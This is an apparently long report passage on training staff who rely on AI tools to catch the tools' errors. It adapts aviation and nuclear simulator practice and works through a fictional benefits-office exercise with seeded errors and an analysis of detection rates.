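AI errors can also be harder to recognise. A reactor operator can memorise the logic of a circuit and notice when it misbehaves, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out, but many AI systems give their users little information about how they reach an answer. Operators can still struggle with a misleading instrument. All seven Halden crews with a false valve light missed their time limit, although they had other readings that conflicted with the light. When an AI tool gives a fluent reason for paying a claim that the policy excludes, that reason may fit everything else on the assessor's screen, and the contradiction may be in a policy document that nobody has opened.

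AI tools may also change more often than a cockpit or a control room. A supplier can release a new version, and the work can change until it no longer resembles the data the tool was trained on. The three nuclear regulators warn that earlier evidence of a system's performance can quickly become out of date. What staff have learned about the system's mistakes can also quickly become out of date.

Finally, most people who use AI at work hold no licence for it. EASA can propose that pilots' licences take account of AI, and the NRC can refuse a licence to an operator who fails a simulator test. An insurance assessor usually answers only to an employer, who may prefer to use the training time for processing claims. One advantage of having no licence is that the employer can experiment with an exercise without putting anyone's career at risk.

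These differences affect the eight practices unequally.

| Practice | Verdict | Condition or change |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory recurrent sessions | Needs change | Schedule them after important changes to the tool as well as at intervals |
| A replica matched to the tool in use | Needs change | Copy the tool and the surrounding work, and have specialists set the answers |
| A failure list built from incident reports | Carries over | Add errors found by rechecking approved work |
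| False information as well as outages | Carries over | Give false information most of the time |
| A rehearsed independent check | Carries over for some tasks, fails for others | Staff need evidence that does not come from the tool |
| Varied, unannounced failures within an announced session | Carries over for teaching | It fails as a measure of everyday attention |
| Replay and debrief | Needs change | Save the tool's outputs and supply the consequences |
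| Work without the tool | Needs change | Practise the skills needed for checking or for an outage |

### Recurrent sessions and replicas

Making the sessions compulsory is sensible because people who trust a tool too much have little reason to volunteer. The right interval between sessions is harder to determine. The benefit of seeing one failure lasted for two hours in Berlin, which is little evidence of how long it would last over a year at work. An employer that copied aviation's intervals would be guessing. It could do better by bringing some staff back after three months and others after six, then comparing how many errors each group caught.

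A fixed training schedule also works poorly if the tool changes between sessions. Suppose an update makes the insurer's tool better at reading invoices but worse at applying exclusions. Staff who learned to watch for wrong sums would be checking for the wrong errors. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise considering how to structure training so it can adapt as AI systems evolve. After each update, the insurer could run the same few hundred test claims through the old and new versions, and hold a training session only if the pattern of errors had changed.

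A talk about the limits of AI would not be an adequate substitute, since warnings alone did little for the Berlin students.

Building a replica of the tool itself should be cheaper than building a replica cockpit. The employer can often use a separate copy of the same software, and needs no motion system or measurements from test flights. However, the copy has to match the version that staff use. Nuclear plant owners face a similar problem when their simulator lags behind the plant, but they usually know when somebody has modified a pump, while an office may learn of a supplier's update only when the tool's answers look different.

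The replica should include the work surrounding the tool, because staff find the evidence against a wrong answer in that work. If trainers put the one relevant clause of a policy beside the recommendation, they remove most of the difficulty. The exercise should use the full policy, the usual number of attachments and a realistic deadline.

The instructor also needs to control the error. Instructors cannot rely on a live AI tool to make a particular mistake on demand, so the wrong recommendation usually has to come from a saved or edited output. If a trainee then asks the tool a follow-up question, an unrealistic reply could cause negative training. Instructors can reduce this risk by trying likely questions on the real tool beforehand. If a question exposes the mistake there, it should also expose it in the exercise.

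### Choosing what goes wrong

Incident reports are as useful for training staff who use AI tools as for training pilots, because they let trainers concentrate on mistakes that have already happened instead of inventing dramatic ones. EASA wants organisations to monitor AI systems in service and to give users, suppliers and others a way to report vulnerabilities, risks and bias. An employer could use the same information to plan exercises.

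However, reports will miss many of the errors that matter most, because nobody noticed them. If the insurer pays an excluded claim, for example, the customer is unlikely to complain. A list built only from reports would therefore overrepresent the mistakes that staff already catch. To correct this, the insurer could have specialists reassess a random sample of approved claims without seeing the tool's advice. If they rechecked 500 claims and found 10 wrong approvals, those 10 would be better training material than a much longer list of errors that staff had caught.

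A newly installed tool has no incident history, and even a candid supplier cannot list every weakness. EASA expects AI systems to fail in ways nobody has yet identified, including through chains of errors. Trainers should therefore include some mistakes that carry over from one step of the work to another, even if no incident report describes them.

Exercises need to cover false information as well as outages, and office training should spend more time on false information. Staff may need a fallback when a tool stops working, but they don't need practice noticing that it has stopped.

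Practice in Berlin helped only with the kind of failure people had experienced, so an insurer should also train staff separately for wrong sums, overlooked exclusions, invented facts and missing documents. Training should include cases where staff confuse their own tasks with the tool's. For example, an assessor might assume that the tool checks each claim against earlier ones for fraud, when the procedure leaves that check to the assessor.

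Variety in training is also worth copying. It helped the Delft pilots, and though the benefit may not extend to checking documents, varying the errors takes little effort. An exclusion can appear in a policy's main text, in an amendment or in a letter from the broker. If exercises always put it in the same place, staff may learn to check only there.

Telling staff that an exercise is taking place, but not what will go wrong, keeps false answers out of real work but makes staff unusually alert. NRC examiners face this problem too, and it is worse when errors are rare. Suppose the insurer's tool is wrong in 2 per cent of its recommendations and each claim takes five minutes to assess. Staff could assess 24 claims in a two-hour session, and at the real error rate only about four in ten sessions would contain an error. If trainers include three errors in a session, the tool is wrong more than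 six times as often as usual.

Staff can learn from a session like that what errors look like and how to find them, but their results don't measure how many errors they would catch in normal work. The high error rate could also teach them to reject correct recommendations. Trainers can limit this by grading unnecessary rejections as well as missed errors, and by running some sessions in which every recommendation is correct.

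### Checking without the tool's help

Pilots can compare a doubtful airspeed with the aeroplane's pitch and engine power, which do not depend on the blocked probe. In some office tasks, staff can check a tool's output equally well. An assessor can read the total on the original invoice, and a lawyer can look up a case that a tool has cited. Practising such checks makes sense, especially the tedious ones, because the Berlin students were most likely to skip the checks that took the most effort.

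Practice should also deal with people who look at the evidence without taking it in. Assessors could write down an invoice's total before they see the tool's figure, so that they would have to read the number. The Berlin experiments did not test this method, but it addresses the problem they found more directly than adding a box for assessors to tick to confirm that they have opened the invoice.

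Some checks are less independent than they appear. Asking the tool whether it is sure relies on the same system that made the mistake. A second tool may share the first one's weaknesses, and a colleague who has seen the recommendation may be misled in the same way. The nuclear regulators see a related danger in using one AI system at several reactors, because a single fault could affect them all.

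For other tasks, staff have nothing to check the output against in the time available. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish systems whose output people can verify before acting on it from systems whose output they probably cannot verify within a reasonable time. They call for a robust verification process for the first kind if a failure could seriously affect safety. The second kind has to work properly, or something more reliable has to limit the damage when it fails. Training people to check the second kind would not help much. The same applies in an office if a tool ranks 40,000 job applications overnight and a manager reads only the top 20. The manager can judge those 20 but cannot notice a strong candidate whom the tool ranked last.

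Employers and regulators may also rely on the human check when deciding how much to test the tool. According to EASA, an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need *qualification*, a formal demonstration that it is fit for the job, if people fully and independently verify its outputs. This is reasonable if the verification works, but if reviewers approve outputs without reading them properly, nobody has tested the tool or the review. Before the Air France 447 crash, the safety rating for frozen speed probes similarly relied on a procedure that crews were not using. An organisation that uses human review to justify less testing should first measure how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

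### Replay and debrief

After a simulator session, an instructor can return to the moment before a mistake, restart the model and show what a different action would have done. In an AI exercise, the trainer can return to the same claim, but the tool may give a different answer when asked again. Trainers therefore need to save each question and output, along with the documents the trainee opened.

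Existing proposals would provide some of these records. EASA wants AI systems to log users' errors for later analysis. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that airline training heads have also called for an accessible logbook of what an AI system did and when. Their main concern was AI that assesses trainees, but the same kind of record would let an insurer's trainer reconstruct how an assessor reached a decision.

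A log cannot show what the assessor was thinking, so the trainer should ask what the documents contained before revealing the right answer, as the Berlin researchers did when they stopped the simulation. An assessor who never opened the policy needs different help from one who opened it and missed the exclusion, or one who noticed the contradiction but assumed that the tool was right.

The trainer also has to supply the consequences. In a reactor simulator, the pressure keeps falling until the crew respond, but in an office the effects may appear months later and in another department. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then shuts down more often, which puts more demand on the reactor's safety systems. The person who accepted the recommendation might never connect it with the shutdowns. The trainer can explain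 the connection in a debrief if someone has worked out the likely consequences beforehand.

Simulator training has long used debriefs, but the direct evidence for them is more limited than that might suggest, because the Berlin researchers did not test feedback separately from practice. Feedback is still important in an office exercise, because without it, people who accept a wrong answer may leave believing it was right.

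### Keeping the skill to work unaided

American airline pilots have to practise flying by hand the parts of a flight that the autopilot usually handles. Staff who use AI tools might need similar practice, because they may have to take over when the tool is unavailable and they need to know the job well enough to recognise a bad answer when the tool is working.

Aviation professionals also worry about losing skills, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. In the EASA survey it describes, participants gave eight imagined uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7. The airline training heads feared "cognitive erosion", in which people who rely on AI can no longer think critically when they need to. These informed opinions about what may happen do not measure how much skill people lose or how quickly.

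The two reasons call for different practice. Staff preparing for an outage need to do the whole job at a useful speed. EASA wants users to have contingency plans where possible, such as backup systems or manual processes, and an exercise can show whether the plan is realistic. Suppose a team assesses 400 claims a day with the tool and 100 without it. A two-day outage would leave 600 claims waiting. The insurer might train the team to work faster by hand, or to identify the urgent claims and let the rest wait.

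Preparing people to check the tool requires less. An assessor who no longer needs to type out standard letters can safely become slower at it, but needs to stay good at reading a policy and deciding what it covers. Staff could assess a few claims each month without the tool, then compare their answers with the tool's. This would also give the employer an estimate of how well people do unaided.

Practicing without an AI tool is safer on closed cases than on live ones, because going without a good tool could leave live customers or patients worse off. A mistake on a closed case harms nobody, and the trainer may already know the outcome.

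New recruits need more of this practice than experienced staff, as Bainbridge's point about later generations of operators suggests. An assessor who did the job for ten years before the tool arrived has skills to maintain, but a recruit who has used it since the first day may never have learned to assess claims without it. Recruits should therefore learn to assess ordinary claims before receiving the tool's advice. The nuclear regulators similarly advise considering a minimum level of qualification for people whose jobs AI augments.

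Unaided practice is pointless for tasks that people could never do without the tool, such as searching millions of records for unusual patterns, because there is no skill to preserve. An outage plan for these tasks has to rely on other software or on suspending the work.

### Spending the money on redesign instead

An employer could reasonably object that all the effort spent on training should go into a better tool or workflow. As with MCAS, a software change would protect everyone, including staff who have forgotten their training. If the insurer's tool misreads invoices, ordinary software could add up the items and block any payment that does not match the total. That would prevent more wrong payments than asking hundreds of assessors to check every sum.

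Nuclear and aviation regulators both support this approach to some extent. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend keeping technology as simple as possible, and suggest using conventional systems to limit what an AI system can do. EASA suggests monitoring an AI system's output automatically and falling back on a traditional system when necessary.

The objection is right about errors that a simple rule can catch, tasks where reviewers have no independent evidence, and tools that make mistakes so often that a person has to redo most of the work. Training staff to cope with those problems would waste money and could delay a proper fix.

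Redesign is less effective when nobody can write a rule for the software to apply. Software can check a sum, but it cannot reliably decide whether water that entered through a damaged roof counts as storm damage under an ambiguous policy, so the insurer still needs an assessor. As redesign removes simple errors, the remaining ones are likely to be rarer and harder to detect, and staff will get less practice at finding them. Bainbridge made much the same point about automation in general.

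Many employers also cannot redesign the tool, because it belongs to a supplier. They can change the workflow, for example by requiring a second assessor to decide large claims without seeing the recommendation. But that only moves the check to another person, and the employer still needs to know whether that check works. Extra alerts can also produce false alarms, which can lead staff to ignore warnings.

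An exercise can help an employer choose between training staff and redesigning the tool. If staff miss a planted error on the current screen but catch it on a redesigned one, the redesign is probably the better investment. If they miss it on both, the employer can try automating the check or removing the decision from the tool. Recurrent training is worth paying for when staff still have to find the error themselves and the exercise shows that practice helps them find it.

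## An exercise for AI-assisted staff, worked through

Suppose 12 caseworkers at a public benefits office use an AI assistant. It summarises each claimant's file and recommends a decision, which a caseworker approves or rejects. The office, its rules and all its numbers are fictional, including the results of the exercise. Numbers from real research appear with their source.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a real trial of a similar tool, which summarises interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims.

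*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real experiment, in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles were given 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Some worked without a chatbot, and the rest saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had made right or wrong beforehand. Unaided caseworkers got 49 per cent right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76 per cent. But on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also ignored good advice, and those whose chatbot was always right averaged only 65 per cent on the hardest questions.

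The study did not test training. The researchers also asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas staff in the fictional office's exercise practise looking things up.

### The script

The trainers load 50 closed claims into a copy of the office's system, so nothing the caseworkers do can affect a claimant. Two specialists have already agreed on the right decision for each claim.

For ten of the claims, the trainers prepare both a correct output and a wrong one. Six caseworkers see the wrong output on five of these claims and the correct output on the other five. The other six caseworkers see the reverse. Each caseworker therefore sees five seeded errors, and the trainers can compare how people handle the same claim with a correct output and with a wrong one. If both groups get a claim wrong, the claim itself may be too hard.

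Staff know that this is an exercise and that the assistant may be wrong, but not how often or in what way.

| Seeded error | Errors per person | Example | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted document | 2 | The summary leaves out a hospital letter, and the assistant recommends ending a disability payment | Compare the file's own index with the documents the summary mentions, and read any that are missing |
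| False figure | 2 | The assistant reads a weekly wage of £281 as £182 | Write down the wage from the payslip before looking at the summary |
| Misapplied rule | 1 | The assistant confidently refuses a claim under a residence rule that exempts people leaving hospital | Open the rule, read its exceptions and compare them with the claimant's circumstances |

The omitted document is probably the hardest to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can contain only statements from its source and still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out. A caseworker who checks every sentence of the summary against the file will find nothing wrong, so the caseworker has to start from the file and look for what the summary left out.

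The 50 claims take five hours at six minutes each, so the trainers spread them over two mornings. They make one output in ten wrong, a far higher rate than the office expects in normal work, so that everyone meets several errors.

After the fiftieth claim, the assistant stops working. Eight new claims arrive without summaries, including one from a parent who has no money for food.

### Two critical tasks

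1. **Hold a harmful decision.** One of each person's omitted documents shows that a claimant is still entitled to a disability payment. The caseworker must put the claim on hold and name the missing document within 15 minutes of opening the file, and before approving the recommendation. Approval would stop the payment.
2. **Pay the emergency claim by hand.** The caseworker must find the parent's claim and authorise the right amount within 30 minutes of losing the assistant, when the day's last payment run closes.

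Both tasks are actions that a trainer can time, as in a nuclear licensing examination.

### The debrief

The trainer asks each caseworker these questions before revealing any answers:

- What was the main reason for the assistant's recommendation?
- Which documents did you open, and what did they say?
- Where you rejected a recommendation, what made you doubt it, and what did you check?
- When the assistant stopped, how did you decide which claim to do first?
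- Is there anything you now think you should have looked at?

Seven of the 12 caseworkers complete the first critical task, holding the disability claim, and ten complete the second. Of the five who fail the first, three never opened the hospital letter, and two opened it but cannot say what it recommended. The first three need to practise comparing the index with the summary, while the other two need to practise noting what a document says before they look at the assistant's advice.

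### How much the score can tell the office

Staff catch 39 of the 60 seeded errors, or 65 per cent. They catch 21 of the 24 false figures, 7 of the 12 misapplied rules and only 11 of the 24 omitted documents.

With so few errors, chance can affect the result noticeably. If each error were an independent trial, the standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 60), or about 6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 65 per cent, would then be roughly 53 to 77 per cent.

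But the trials are not independent, because a careful person will tend to catch more of their five errors than a careless one. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. If *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 1.8. The 60 trials then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 49 to 81 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger still, because six people saw each error and one unusually obvious error could raise all six scores.

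Individual scores are even less reliable. A caseworker who catches 65 per cent of errors in the long run would catch two or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. The office can use a low score to start a conversation, but it would be unfair to discipline anyone for it.

Staff also reject 27 of the 540 correct outputs, or 5 per cent. This sample is larger, but the correlation matters more because each person reviews 45 correct outputs. With the same correlation of 0.2, the 540 outputs give only about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 14 per cent.

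### What the errors and rejections cost

If the assistant is wrong 1 per cent of the time in normal work, 10,000 outputs would contain 100 errors, of which staff would catch 65 and miss 35. They would also reject 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs, or 495. Only about one in nine of their rejections would be justified, compared with 39 of 66 in the exercise.

Each needless rejection takes up staff time. In *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the British minister Alex Norris (2026) said that the Home Office tool let officials review a transcript 23 minutes faster on average. If redoing a claim from the file took the benefits office the same 23 minutes, 495 needless rejections would take about 190 hours. At six minutes each, the 10,000 claims would otherwise take 1,000 hours, so the rejections would add almost a fifth to the workload. The office would spend nearly three hours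 on needless rework for every error it caught.

That is worthwhile if the typical error stops someone's disability payment, but not if it changes a payment by a few pence. Claimants also have to wait while staff redo their claims, and some will get a wrong decision because a caseworker rejected a correct recommendation.

The 1 per cent error rate is an assumption and may be too low. Before the asylum pilot, specialists removed 9 per cent of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. For clinical summaries, *Flow-by-Flow* cites hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. Policy questions are harder for AI models. In Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, a test on American food benefits, the leading model scored about 77 per cent.

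The balance between useful and needless rejections depends heavily on this rate:

| Real error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 35 | 495 | 12% |
| 3% | 195 | 105 | 485 | 29% |
| 9% | 585 | 315 | 455 | 56% |

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The table assumes that staff catch 65 per cent of errors, no matter how rare errors are. Research on visual search suggests that they would catch a smaller share when errors are rare, a pattern psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent of trials.

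Experts doing their normal jobs may be affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one test session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew the later session was a study. But an announced exercise for caseworkers differs from their normal work in the same way, so they may miss more errors in normal work than the exercise suggests.

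People can miss more targets because they have become worse at recognising them or because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. There were signs that small studies exaggerated the effect.

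If caseworkers behave similarly, the exercise will overstate both how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. Suppose they are more reluctant to reject anything in normal work, and so catch only 45 per cent of errors. If they are still as good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, the usual statistical model of such decisions predicts that they will reject about 1.6 per cent of correct outputs instead of 5 per cent. In 10,000 outputs with a 1 per cent error rate, they would catch 45 errors, miss 55 and reject about 150 correct outputs.

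The size of the drop is a guess, because reading a benefits file is not much like searching an image. The size may also depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Caseworkers seldom get such feedback, so their shift might be smaller.

### False threats in real luggage

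Airport security staff face a more extreme version of this problem, because most will rarely or never see a real bomb on their screens. Many airports use *threat image projection*, software that adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that the image was fake. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure their performance. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

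A high score does not show that a screener would find the same share of real threats, partly because the false ones can look false. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from an airport where staff normally detected 88 per cent of such images. The researchers had deliberately included extra images that staff had missed. After adjusting for this, they found that 34 per cent looked wrongly placed or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8 per cent when it put the threat in a bag. A screener might therefore learn to spot bad editing. The benefits office has the same problem if a false wage appears in a summary that otherwise reads differently from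 the assistant's usual work.

Planted targets can also improve detection, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar ones, and the researchers added trials that always contained a target. The students then found more of the rare letters in the ordinary trials. But when they had to look for both T and O, and the added trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. The benefit of practice was just as specific in the Berlin experiments.

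Detection can also improve just because people report more of everything. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added enough extra targets to raise their frequency from 4 to 44 per cent. With images that imitated tumours, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets seemed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one. They also noted that the effect of a short burst of frequent targets fades over a few dozen trials, so for a caseworker who handles 50 claims a day, it could fade during the first day back at work.

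### Changes before the repeat session

The office should first change the assistant's screen, because staff caught fewer than half of the omitted documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court files were about 5 percentage points more accurate, and spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement, with an assistant that cited its sources than with no assistant. This comparison does not show how much the citations helped, and citations cannot lead a caseworker to a document that the assistant ignored. The new screen should therefore list every document in the file that the summary did not use. In the repeat session, six caseworkers can use the new screen and six the old one.

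The trainers also need new errors, preferably real mistakes from past claims. Someone who has not seen these errors should try to spot them from the writing, without opening the files. If that person succeeds, the errors look artificial and the trainers should rewrite them.

Next, the office should measure everyday performance separately from the training session. It could copy the mammogram study by adding fictitious claimants to normal work, with a block on any payments or official records for them. The 12 caseworkers handle about 12,000 claims in four weeks, so 60 fictitious claims with seeded errors would be only about one in 200. Staff should know that the office does this, but not when.

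The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, suggests a similar test in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI systems. The test is "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. The guidance also recommends manageable caseloads and a log of when and why reviewers override the AI. The benefits office could use the log to see whether needless rejections rise after a session.

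Because measurement now happens elsewhere, the trainers can give feedback during the session rather than at the end. They should give it after each seeded error and each needless rejection, but not after every routine approval, because that feedback would mostly remind staff that errors are rare. One of the two mornings should include a long run of claims with no errors.

Finally, the office should decide beforehand what would count as an improvement. Suppose staff catch 48 of 60 errors next time, or 80 per cent. With the same correlation within each person, the margin of error on that 15-point gain is about 21 points, so the gain could easily be luck. Testing the same people twice narrows the margin somewhat, but the second set of errors may be easier. Several offices could pool their results to narrow the margin further. To make the sets of errors comparable, the trainers could write those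 for the next two sessions together and divide them at random.
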